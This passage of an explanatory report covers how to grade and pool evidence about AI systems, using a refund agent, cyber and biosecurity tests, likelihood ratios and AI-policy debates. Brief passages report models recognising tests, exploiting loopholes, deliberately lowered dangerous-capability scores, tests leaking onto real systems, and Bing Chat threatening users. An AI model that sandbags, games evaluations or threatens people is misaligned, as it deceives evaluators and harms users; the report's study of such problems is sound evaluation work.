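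Press coverage reported that gap in the evidence as a finding. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute found that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, but the institute had not tested this. When there are no recorded successes at the more realistic levels, the system may fail there or nobody may have tested it, and an assessor has to record which.

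Tests on live networks, run with the owner's permission, include some of the conditions that less realistic tests lack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten security professionals and several AI agents could find weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were good at searching systematically and pursuing several leads at once. Some versions of the researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

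The agents also reported more nonexistent weaknesses and struggled with graphical interfaces. On a real network, a member of staff has to investigate each false report, whereas in a capture-the-flag challenge a wrong flag is just rejected. The study took place in an operational environment, but at only one organisation, and it predates Mythos Preview, so it can't show how that model would compare.

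If the people who maintain a program confirm a flaw that nobody knew about, the model that found it can't have succeeded by exploiting a badly designed test or remembering a published answer. One confirmed discovery refutes the claim that the model can't find such flaws, but estimating its success rate requires knowing how many programs it examined, how many false reports it made and how much people helped. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that its own model, Mythos Preview, is exceptionally good at finding overlooked flaws. The UK institute plans to track how AI performs at this work on real systems.

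### When a test is less isolated than its label

During 2026, several tests reached real systems even though the people running them believed the tests were isolated. Words like "simulated" or "isolated" in a report describe what the testers intended, so somebody has to check that the environment worked that way before an assessor relies on them.

A mistake here affects the evidence as well as the safety of outsiders. A model that reached outside systems may have found information or tools there that the test was supposed to exclude, so its score no longer describes performance in the intended environment. The assessor also shouldn't raise the result to level 7 because real systems were involved, since nobody had defined what success would mean there or recorded the conditions properly. It is better to treat the contact as an incident and report it separately from the score.

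Before assigning a level, an assessor can ask who verified the isolation, whether that person was independent of the team that built the test, and whether anyone searched the logs afterwards for outside contact. If nobody can answer these questions, the environment is unknown.

### Which way an artificial test errs

In the Oxford study, people using a model did worse than the model alone. Mid-2025 models also helped beginners in the laboratory much less than expected from the models' scores on written tests. In the asthma experiment, by contrast, three of the five models did far better when they could answer freely.

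To predict the direction of the error, an assessor can ask what the artificial test removed. A test tends to overstate performance in real use when it removes obstacles and understate it when it removes resources, and many tests remove both.

| Test | Obstacles it removed | Resources it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style medical cases | Patients who forget or misdescribe symptoms | Follow-up questions and free-text answers |
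| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Obtaining materials, joining the tasks together | Longer practice, specialised biology tools |
| The UK institute's simulated networks | Active defenders, penalties for raising alarms | Computing beyond a fixed budget |

The UK institute limited how much text Mythos Preview could process in each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit (last entry in the table). A better-funded attacker might achieve more with the same model, while a defended network would stop some of its attacks. The institute's results can't show which effect is larger.

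Human users can worsen or improve a system's results. The Oxford participants left out symptoms and passed over correct suggestions, whereas the medical students did much better with a model than without one. In Kenya, good advice had an effect only if the clinicians acted on it. A claim about a system that people will operate should therefore specify who those people are and what training they have. A test with different users should count as a poor match on that feature, even if it is otherwise realistic.

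## Combining evidence, and what ordinal levels cannot express

An assessor who has graded several tests of one system has to reach a single conclusion about it. If the assessor averages the levels, the result depends on which numbers the scale's designers happened to assign to them.

### Why levels must not be averaged

Suppose one supplier has evidence at levels 2, 2 and 8, and a rival has evidence at levels 4, 4 and 5. The rival has the higher average when the levels are labeled 1 to 9. But an ordinal scale gives only an order, so the squared labels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 81 would serve just as well, and with those the first supplier has the higher average.

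| Evidence | Average of the labels | Average of the squared labels | Median of the labels | Median of the squared labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 2, 2 and 8 | 4.0 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Levels 4, 4 and 5 | 4.3 | 19 | 4 | 16 |

The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the average is no basis for choosing a supplier. The median is safer, because the rival leads under either set of labels. But the median depends only on the middle item. Levels 2, 2 and 8 have the same median as levels 2, 2 and 2, so the first supplier gets no credit for its strongest evidence.

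Defence engineers have used a more elaborate version of the same arithmetic, called the system readiness level (SRL). Developed by Brian Sauser and colleagues, it combines the readiness level of each part of a system with an integration level for each pair of parts, a rating of how well the two work together. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) reports that several major defence programmes adopted the SRL without enough scrutiny, and calls its operations on ordinal data "meaningless".

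The calculation divides every level by 9 and then gives each part *i* a score:

> *S*ᵢ = (sum of *I*ᵢⱼ × *T*ⱼ over every part *j* connected to *i*) ÷ (number of those parts)

Here *T*ⱼ is the readiness of part *j* and *I*ᵢⱼ is the integration level between parts *i* and *j*. Each part counts as perfectly connected to itself. The SRL is the average of these scores.

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, works through a system with three parts at readiness levels 9, 6 and 6. The link between the first and second parts is at level 1, the link between the second and third is at level 7, and the first and third are not connected. The system's SRL is 0.52. Adding a perfect link between the first and third parts raises it to 0.58. It also raises the third part's own score from 0.59 to 0.73, which is higher than its readiness level alone would give (6 ÷ 9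 = 0.67), although nobody has tested that part any further. Neither SRL shows that one link is at level 1, which is the most worrying fact about the system.

Kujawski reproduces an email in which Sauser replies that the SRL has worked well as a management tool for all of his customers. This is weak evidence, because managers can find a number convenient even if it is wrong. Kujawski also borrows an example from Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*. Huge losses are far less likely in a group of borrowers who all have credit scores of 615 than in a group where half score 550 and half score 680, even though both groups average 615.

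### Attempts to give the levels weights

If the steps between levels are unequal, one remedy is to estimate their sizes. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, did this with the analytic hierarchy process. In this method, someone judges how many times more mature each level is than every other level, and a calculation finds the weights that best fit those judgments. If level 6 is judged twice as mature as level 4, and level 4 twice as mature as level 2, the weights for levels 6, 4 and 2 will be in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The usual labels of 1 to 9 deviated from Conrow's weights by 166% on average.

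*Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) quotes weights from an earlier version of this work and applies them to two sets of six technologies. All six in one set are at level 6. The other set has levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8, which also average 6.

| Readiness level | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrow's weight | 1.14 | 1.97 | 2.74 | 4.26 | 6.81 |

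With the weights, the uniform set averages 2.7 and the mixed set 3.4, so the mixed set now looks more mature. But the study that Bakke and Haskins took the sets from found the uniform set clearly less likely to run late. Better weights therefore don't make the average reliable if one immature part can delay the whole project.

Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, also question the weights themselves. They object that Conrow converted expert opinions into numbers without a clear measure of maturity, and that he assumed one set of weights would fit every technology. They measured maturity by development time and calculated separate weights for seven NASA aeronautics projects. Moving from level 5 to level 6 took 0.2 years for a thermal barrier and 6 years for a fibre seal, so no single set of weights could describe both.

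Even researchers who calculate such weights can misread them. Fahimian and Behdinan give the thermal barrier a weight of 0.12 at level 2 and 0.24 at level 6, and conclude that the last step took twice as long as the first. But the weights reflect total time since the start of the project. In their data, the first step took 0.4 years and the last took 0.2.

These weights are also a problem for competence claims because they measure maturity or development time, not the strength of evidence. How much a step up the evidence ladder adds depends on the claim. For the refund agent, real customer messages are a much harder test than invented ones if most of its mistakes come from confusing requests, but they add little if most are in arithmetic.

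### The satellite solar arrays

Fahimian and Behdinan support their warning about ordinal numbers with the case of the 702 communications satellite. Drawing on Conrow, they say its solar array was at level 6 "when launched" and that calculations with ordinal levels indicated no cost growth or delay. Six of the satellites later lost power in orbit, which led to insurance claims of $1.04 billion.

The original rating comes from GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), which uses "launch" to mean the start of product development, not a rocket launch. GAO counted the satellite as a success because its development had not gone over budget or fallen behind schedule. GAO based that judgment on the results so far, not on a calculation from the levels.

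The rating may also have been for a different part from the one that failed. GAO says Hughes, the original manufacturer, spent more than ten years developing a new type of solar cell and used it on an earlier satellite before starting on the 702. According to Flight International, the fault was in the concentrators, angled reflectors along the sides of the arrays that directed extra sunlight onto the cells. They fogged over, reducing the satellites' power and shortening their lives. Six satellites were already in orbit when the problem surfaced in 2001. Flight International puts the claims at more than $1.6 billion, so the size of the loss is also uncertain. In Satellite News' *Boeing Aims To Clear Insurance Cloud* (2004), the head of Boeing's satellite business promised never to fly the concentrator design again.

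The case is therefore poor evidence that bad arithmetic caused the loss, but it better supports the point that a level covers only the part and conditions tested. A rating for solar cells doesn't cover the reflectors beside them, and ground tests may not show how either will age in orbit. GAO considered level 6 the highest a space technology could reach without operating in space, so requiring a higher level before development would not have been a practical safeguard.

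### Differences that a level hides

Two tests at the same level can differ greatly in how much they reveal. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, AI agents develop a solution using cases they can see, and the benchmark then scores it on hidden ones. The three strongest models scored this way averaged 48 on the hidden cases but would have averaged 64 on the visible ones. Both scores come from a benchmark, so an assessor who recorded only the environment would give them the same level.

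Benchmarks at the same level can also rank systems differently. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which correlations between the benchmarks' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the agents identically.

Some tests, such as the refund pilot and the simulated copy, can't be ranked against each other by realism. One test is clearly more realistic than another only if it matches the target setting at least as well in every feature and better in at least one. This is a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked.

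Pairs of tests in which each is more realistic on some features may be common. Suppose assessors compare tests on seven features, and either test in a pair is equally likely to be more realistic on each feature, independently of the others. One test would be more realistic on all seven in only one pair out of 64. The true share is probably higher, because real features tend to improve together. Even so, a scale from 1 to 9 forces every pair into an order or a tie. Assessors could rank a trial that included all kinds of live requests, with staff checking decisions only afterwards, above both of the retailer's tests without deciding which of the two is more realistic.

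### Four ways to pool evidence

Reporting the highest level reached is the simplest way to combine several tests. It suits questions about maturity, such as whether the agent has ever worked with live customers. It is too generous for judging competence, because later failures can never lower the result.

Under the weakest-link rule, the overall rating is the lowest level. This makes sense for parts that a system can't do without, but much less sense for several tests of the same ability. If the retailer ran a benchmark after a successful pilot, its rating would drop from 7 to 3 even if the agent passed the benchmark. Kujawski suggests a milder version that keeps two minimums, one for the parts and one for the links between them. His example system would be rated (6, 1), where the 1 is for the bad link.

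Kujawski's other suggestion is a profile, which lists how many items are at each level and gives no total. For the same system, the profile shows two parts at level 6, one at level 9, one link at level 1 and one at level 7. A profile of the refund agent should also include the results and the number of cases, so that the disappointing tests remain visible. The drawback is that two purchasers can read the same profile and reach different conclusions. He concedes that neither alternative can estimate the cost or delay still to come.

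A likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio can express whether the result counts for or against the claim and how strongly, but someone has to supply the two probabilities.

| Pooling rule | Refund agent now | After passing one more benchmark | After failing one more benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level reached | 7 | 7 | 7 |
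| Weakest link | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Profile | Three results | Four results | Four results, including the failure |
| Likelihood ratios | A probability | Slightly higher | Much lower |

### Likelihood ratios for the refund agent

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains that an ideal reasoner multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If the pieces are independent, their order makes no difference.

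> Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The retailer has to decide what counts as a pass before looking at the results. Suppose it chooses 90% for the public benchmark and 57 out of 60 for the pilot, so the agent passed both. Suppose also that a competent agent passes the benchmark 95% of the time and an incompetent one 60% of the time, and that the figures for the pilot are 85% and 15%. The last column starts from even odds, meaning the retailer initially considers the claim as likely to be true as false.

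| Result | Probability if competent | Probability if incompetent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the benchmark | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Passes the pilot | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 85% |
| Fails the benchmark | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Fails the pilot | 15% | 85% | 0.18 | 15% |

If the tests are independent, passing both multiplies the odds of competence by about 9, which raises the probability to about 90%. Most of the increase comes from the pilot.

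Failing the benchmark is stronger evidence of incompetence than failing the pilot, because nearly every competent agent passes the benchmark, whereas a competent agent could fail a pilot of 60 requests through bad luck. An agent that passed the pilot but failed the benchmark would have only about a 41% probability of being competent, yet the highest-level rule would still give it a 7. A ranking by realism can't show that the strength of a test's evidence depends on the result, because it gives each test the same position whether the agent passes or fails.

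SecureBio makes a similar argument for computer tests of dangerous biological knowledge. If a model does badly even though testers tried hard to get its best performance, that is some reason to think it poses no corresponding danger. The argument depends on good elicitation. If a faulty set-up made competent refund agents fail the benchmark 20% of the time, the ratio for a failure would weaken from 0.125 to 0.5. SecureBio also warns that wrongly ruling out a biological danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so a safety evaluator may want stronger evidence of inability than a purchaser would.

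Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies likelihood ratios to tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. A test is more informative the more its results differ between safe and unsafe models. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 9. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attack doesn't change the odds, despite the attack's high success rate. Similarly, a refund benchmark that almost every agent passes can't identify the good ones.

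One of Kaur's examples shows how easily intuition goes wrong. A tester sends a model 520 prompts to find out whether it produces harmful output 1% of the time or 0.5%. Finding no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Finding one also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because at 1% the tester should expect about five. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and finding one favours the higher rate by about 1.5.

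The refund pilot is also much better at distinguishing a good agent from a poor one than from one that narrowly misses the standard. An agent that settles 96.5% of requests correctly would pass, by getting at least 57 out of 60 right, about 84% of the time. An agent that settles 90% would pass about 14% of the time. These figures are close to the assumed 85% and 15%. But an agent that settles 94% also falls short of the claim, and it would pass about 51% of the time. A pass is only about 1.6 times as likely from the 96.5% agent as from this one.

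### Repeated tests with shared flaws

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent once we know whether the agent is competent. Five passes on independent benchmarks, each with a ratio of 1.6, would raise the probability of competence to about 91%, slightly more than passing the benchmark and the pilot would.

Suppose, however, that all five benchmarks use requests with no missing information. Suppose also that half of all incompetent agents fail only when customers leave something out, so they pass every benchmark. The other half pass each one 20% of the time. As before, 60% of incompetent agents pass any given benchmark.

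| Benchmarks passed | Probability of competence if independent | Probability of competence with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 71% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 61% |

If the benchmarks share a flaw, passing a second one slightly raises the probability that the agent is competent, but passing more slightly lowers it. This is because a competent agent occasionally fails a benchmark by accident, while agents that benefit from the flaw never do. One pilot with untidy requests would provide stronger evidence than any number of additional benchmarks like these.

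Such flaws are common in current tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a review that found serious validity failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Some allowed a trivial agent to pass, and others gave credit for incorrect work. The paper notes that running more tasks can't remove such biases.

It also found that rankings hold up better than absolute scores when evaluators run only part of a benchmark. A flaw that raises every agent's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Rankings are useful to a purchaser choosing between two agents, but the supplier's claim of 95% is about an absolute level of performance.

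The shared flaw can also come from the model being tested. If the model recognises tests and follows one strategy in all of them, every result reflects that strategy. Kaur shows that the total information from any number of such tests is limited by how much the strategy reveals, so the evaluator can't count each test's information separately.

### Where the numbers could come from

The most direct way to estimate the ratios is to collect results from the same systems on both the benchmark and a realistic test. The retailer, or more plausibly an industry body, could find agents with well-documented records in real use and check how many of the good ones and how many of the bad ones had passed the benchmark.

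This would take many agents. If 12 out of 20 incompetent agents passed, the estimate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 39% to 78%. If competent agents passed 95% of the time, the ratio of the two pass rates could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5. The sample could also be misleading, because companies mostly deploy agents that have done well on benchmarks. Agents that failed a benchmark but would have worked well in practice may have no record to study.

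*OWE-Bench* shows why a correction from one set of tasks may not fit another. On five of the nine tasks where the visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the visible scores were at most 3.1 points too high. Where the hidden cases tested something new, the gap was larger and the visible scores were less reliable for predicting which version of a solution would do best on the hidden cases. The agents did not anticipate this, and on one group of tasks they predicted hidden scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33.

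Paired results from a competition described in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* similarly depended on the type of task. In its planning track, the public and private rankings agreed to some extent, although private scores were 11.3 points lower on average. The execution track had only 13 pairs, and the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so the public results might have been somewhat informative, useless or misleading.

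Medicine has long used surrogate endpoints, which are quick measures, such as blood pressure, that stand in for later outcomes, such as strokes. Kaur notes that relying on a surrogate requires it to predict the real outcome in the population concerned. For the refund agent, the benchmark would have to predict correct settlements for this retailer's customers.

That relationship can also break down once people act on it. If the supplier trains its agent on tasks very similar to the benchmark's, the score may rise without the agent handling refunds any better. SecureBio expects the same problem when biology tests start to influence regulation, and adds that a company could deliberately lower a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

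SecureBio proposes "correlates of uplift", benchmark tasks that could stand in for uplift studies. Researchers would record in detail how participants used a model in the laboratory, then look for benchmark tasks that reproduce the model's successes and failures. If one model helped participants avoid a common mistake in a laboratory method and another did not, a benchmark question about that method should show the same difference. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an adequately large uplift study costs millions.

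This is difficult because, as a comment on the post explains, researchers would have to judge both whether a newer model would have given a participant better advice and whether that advice would have led to success. Participants in the Oxford medical study often failed to act on correct suggestions, so better advice would not guarantee success.

### Correcting many cheap tests with a few realistic ones

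Paired results can also correct a biased simulation without any likelihood ratios. The technique is called prediction-powered inference, and it estimates a success rate in the target setting directly:

> Estimate = average simulated score on all requests + average of (live score − simulated score) on the paired requests

Suppose the retailer simulates 3,000 requests drawn at random from its full range, and also has the agent handle a random 60 of them live. The agent gets 96% of the 3,000 right in simulation. On the 60, it gets 57 right live and 59 right in simulation, a difference of −3.3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 96 − 3.3 = 92.7%. This is lower than the live result of 95% because the 60 requests seem to have been unusually easy. The agent got 98% of them right in simulation, compared with 96% of all 3,000.

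How much the simulation helps depends on whether the same requests fail in simulation and live. If the one request that failed in simulation also failed live, the estimate is about as precise as one from 86 live requests. If that request succeeded live, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 43, and the retailer would have done better to ignore the simulation. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough with so few failures. The retailer can't tell the two cases apart from the totals, which are 57 and 59 in both.

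*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that multiplies every simulated score by an adjustable weight. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the simulation is biased. A well-chosen weight also ensures that the simulation doesn't make the estimate less precise. In practice, analysts may have to choose the weight from limited data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions can fail to improve the final estimate and sometimes make it worse.

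In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They tested two control programs in 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of additional simulations.

| Control program and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
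|---|---|---|
| Program trained to move a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose program, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The last two rows involve the same program and nearly the same test. When Badithela and colleagues left out one starting position that was difficult both in reality and in simulation, the correlation disappeared. The simulation apparently distinguished a hard position from easy ones but didn't predict which attempts would fail from the easy positions. A refund simulation might likewise show that expensive requests are harder for the agent without showing which cheap ones it will get wrong.

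Running more simulations also stops helping at some point, because the 60 paired trials limit the precision of the estimate. The researchers found little further gain even when they increased the number of simulations to 50,000. They also had to draw the extra objects from a digital library that only approximated their real collection, so the additional simulations did not fully meet the method's requirement of random sampling from one population. The retailer's original pilot has a worse version of this problem. It contained only low-value requests, so it could correct the simulation for those but not for expensive ones.

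### The objection about false precision

Critics can object that likelihood ratios make guesses look like measurements. Nobody has measured how often incompetent refund agents pass this pilot, yet the calculation gives a probability of 90%. A manager may remember that number and forget the assumptions. Kaur labels her own comparison of testing procedures illustrative, but others tend to drop such labels when they quote results.

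The usual reply is that every way of combining evidence makes assumptions like these. Someone who trusts a pilot over a benchmark must believe that incompetent agents are less likely to pass the pilot than the benchmark, and expressing that belief as a percentage lets others challenge it. Unaided judgment can also introduce errors. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* refers to decades of research in which people updated their beliefs differently from the ideal calculation.

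The reply works best if the retailer reports a range. Under more cautious assumptions, where incompetent agents pass the benchmark 80% of the time and the pilot 30%, and competent agents pass the pilot 80% of the time, the claim has about a 76% chance of being true after the agent passes both tests. Under more generous ones, where incompetent agents pass the benchmark 50% of the time and the pilot 10%, and competent agents pass the pilot 90% of the time, the chance is about 94%. The result also depends on the starting odds. With the original assumptions, a retailer that initially gave the claim only a 20% chance of being true would end up at 69%.

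The retailer can also work backwards from its conclusion. With its other original assumptions unchanged, the probability of competence stays above 80% as long as incompetent agents pass the pilot less than about a third of the time. Its refund staff may be unable to say whether that pass rate is 10% or 20%, but they can probably judge whether an incompetent agent would pass a third of the time. If they can't, the retailer should publish the profile of results without a probability.

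## Deciding how much evidence is enough, and when a grade expires

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it. A retailer could sensibly run a supervised pilot with an agent that has only a 60% chance of meeting the standard, and still refuse to let that agent pay large refunds alone.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *T* the cost of trusting an agent that isn't competent, and *D* the cost of doubting one that is. Using the agent has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *T*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. Using it is cheaper when:

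> *p* > *T* ÷ (*T* + *D*)

Suppose an incompetent agent with control of all refunds would cost the retailer $450,000 before anyone noticed, while rejecting a competent one would cost $50,000 in staff time. The retailer should then approve the agent only if the probability that it is competent is above 90%. If the agent handled only low-value refunds and both mistakes cost $50,000, a probability above 50% would be enough. A daily limit on payments reduces *T*, the loss from approving an incompetent agent, so the retailer needs less evidence.

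Lavin and colleagues use a similar calculation for each requirement of a machine-learning project, multiplying the probability of failure by a value from 1 to 10. Estimating the harm in money is better where possible, because a ten-point scale can't show that one harm is 1,000 times worse than another.

The table applies this reasoning to the refund agent, using the Unified AIRL. The minimums are suggestions for this example, not a published standard.

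| Decision | Main cost of a mistake | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the supplier to a trial | A few days of staff time | Level 3 |
| Start a pilot in which staff release payments | Staff time, some annoyed customers | Level 4 |
| Let the agent pay low-value refunds alone | Small overpayments until someone notices | Level 7, on a random sample of low-value requests |
| Let the agent pay all refunds alone | Large losses and long disputes | Level 7, on a random sample of all requests, followed by monitoring |

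### Ruling out a dangerous ability

A buyer wants to know how a system will usually perform with the buyer's own prompts and tools, so results obtained with extra elicitation are misleading and a single success is weak evidence. A safety evaluator wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of the system. This requires extra elicitation, and a single success can prove that the ability exists.

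A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. SecureBio usually treats scores as lower bounds on a model's ability, because someone with time and money can add tools, train the model on specialist data or write better prompts. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, then by the formula above, the evaluator needs to be about 99.9% sure that the model is harmless before clearing it.

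Suppose also that the evaluator starts out 90% sure the model is harmless, and that a harmless model does badly on the test 95% of the time. If thorough elicitation means a dangerous model does badly only 5% of the time, a bad score raises the probability that the model is harmless to 99.4%. If weak elicitation lets a dangerous model do badly 30% of the time, a bad score raises it to 96.6%. Neither is enough, so the evaluator would need further independent tests or would have to recommend safeguards anyway.

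The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The developers acted because they could not exclude the danger, which is a much lower bar than proving it. The report adds that such tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise them or exploit loopholes.

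A more realistic study doesn't remove the problem. According to SecureBio, an uplift study with too few participants or the wrong tasks may find no effect because it could not have detected one. Usefulness may also jump suddenly, while benchmark scores tend to rise more smoothly. SecureBio gives the example of coding agents, which people adopted very quickly once they became good enough for many real tasks.

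For some dangers, the most realistic evidence would be the harm itself. SecureBio therefore argues that biosecurity must accept more uncertainty in advance than drug approval does. Weidinger and colleagues add that finding a risk early makes it cheaper to fix. Records of actual failures can still improve later tests. For example, a US database of medical device incidents revealed failures affecting some racial groups, which led to new guidance on who should take part in trials.

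A clean record can also be too short to be reassuring. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. With 95% confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

### The dispute over waiting

People who want governments to wait for stronger evidence argue that benchmarks are a weak basis for costly rules. Weidinger and colleagues' criticism of benchmarks partly supports them, but a score that is a poor guide to real performance is a poor reason to approve a system as well as to ban one.

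Casper and colleagues quote several versions of the objection. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Members of Congress who opposed California's AI bill SB 1047 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

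Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it arose. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so a rule that requires data before anyone acts will neglect harms that are hard to measure. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to examine who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular request is wrong.

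SecureBio objects to the time and money that large uplift studies take. Researchers might repeat one once a year, but developers release models much more often. For example, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had inconclusive results, which came out in 2026, after companies had already had to choose safeguards for those models. A regulator who required such a trial for every release would usually be judging a model that its developer had already replaced.

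Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

Much of the dispute disappears once the two sides specify which action the evidence is meant to justify. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders and incident reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU fully required post-release monitoring reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research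 Priorities* (2026) likewise calls on policymakers to generate evidence by setting up reporting by leading developers.

Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering a model practically negligible. That is plausible for a form that a few large companies fill in, but they didn't measure it, and outside risk assessments would cost more. Their argument also doesn't settle the hardest case, which is whether to restrict a model when the only evidence of a catastrophic danger comes from computer tests.

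One proposal for that case is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues discuss an article by seventeen researchers who want strong evidence for "highly committal" policies and a blueprint that matches conditions to responses. Casper and colleagues find the blueprint too vague to guide anyone. Transformer compares it to if-then commitments, in which developers state in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain ability. An if-then rule needs a named test, a score and a stated level of elicitation, or people will argue about whether its condition has been met.

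Existing rules often use criteria other than how realistic a test is. Some laws and proposals apply extra duties to any model whose development used more than a certain amount of computing power or money. Casper and colleagues defend these thresholds as a stopgap until governments can evaluate risks well, although computing power and spending don't measure what a model can do. Developers' safety frameworks are mostly voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

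*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14303 directs US agencies to base decisions on reproducible and transparent science. Agencies that apply this strictly could favour a public benchmark, which anyone can rerun, over a record of real incidents. They could also exclude the most relevant biological tests, which evaluators may have to keep secret because publishing them would spread dangerous information.

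### Which test to buy

Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, by SecureBio's estimate, and a large uplift study costs millions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs far less, but can still be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of HELM, a large set of language-model tests. Running it on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

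Even the cheapest test is a waste of money if no result could change the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose the retailer gives the claim about all refunds a 60% chance of being true and needs 90% to allow unsupervised use. Passing another public benchmark, which 95% of competent agents and 60% of incompetent ones pass, would raise the probability to about 70%, and failing would lower it. The retailer would reject unsupervised use either way.

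A trial on a random sample of live requests could change the decision. If competent agents pass it 95% of the time and incompetent ones 5%, a pass would raise the probability that the agent is competent to about 97%.

| Option | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Reject the agent now | 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000 |
| Use the agent now | 0.4 × $450,000 = $180,000 |
| Run the trial, then use the agent only if it passes | (0.4 × 0.05 × $450,000) + (0.6 × 0.05 × $50,000) = $10,500 |

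The trial saves $19,500 compared with the best choice available without it, so the retailer should pay up to that amount, or about $42 to check each of the 460 requests.

### When a grade expires

A grade applies to one system in one setting, and either can change. After any change to a component of a deployed system, Lavin and colleagues require the component to return to level 7 of their scale, where developers integrate the technology with existing systems, or to an earlier level. They call this return an "embedded" switchback, which the process prescribes in advance. A discovery switchback happens when developers find a technical gap, and a review switchback happens when reviewers send a component back. In each case the component must meet the lower level's requirements and pass its reviews again, so retraining the model on more data is not enough.

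The rule makes sense even for small changes. Lavin and colleagues cite a principle from software research that in machine learning "changing anything changes everything". For example, a new payment tool might return longer messages and leave the agent less room to process the customer's complaint.

Developers can prepare for such changes with what Lavin and colleagues call a golden dataset, a fixed set of cases on which they compare each model with its successor. They can also run a new version in shadow mode, where it processes live data but its output has no effect. A golden dataset gives a quick warning that performance has dropped, but it can't reveal a change in the workload because its cases stay the same.

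A change in the workload can invalidate a grade even if the software stays the same. Suppose an agent correctly handles 98% of simple requests and 70% of difficult ones. If 5% of requests are difficult, it gets 96.6% right overall. Its overall success rate falls below the claimed 95% once more than about 11% of requests are difficult.

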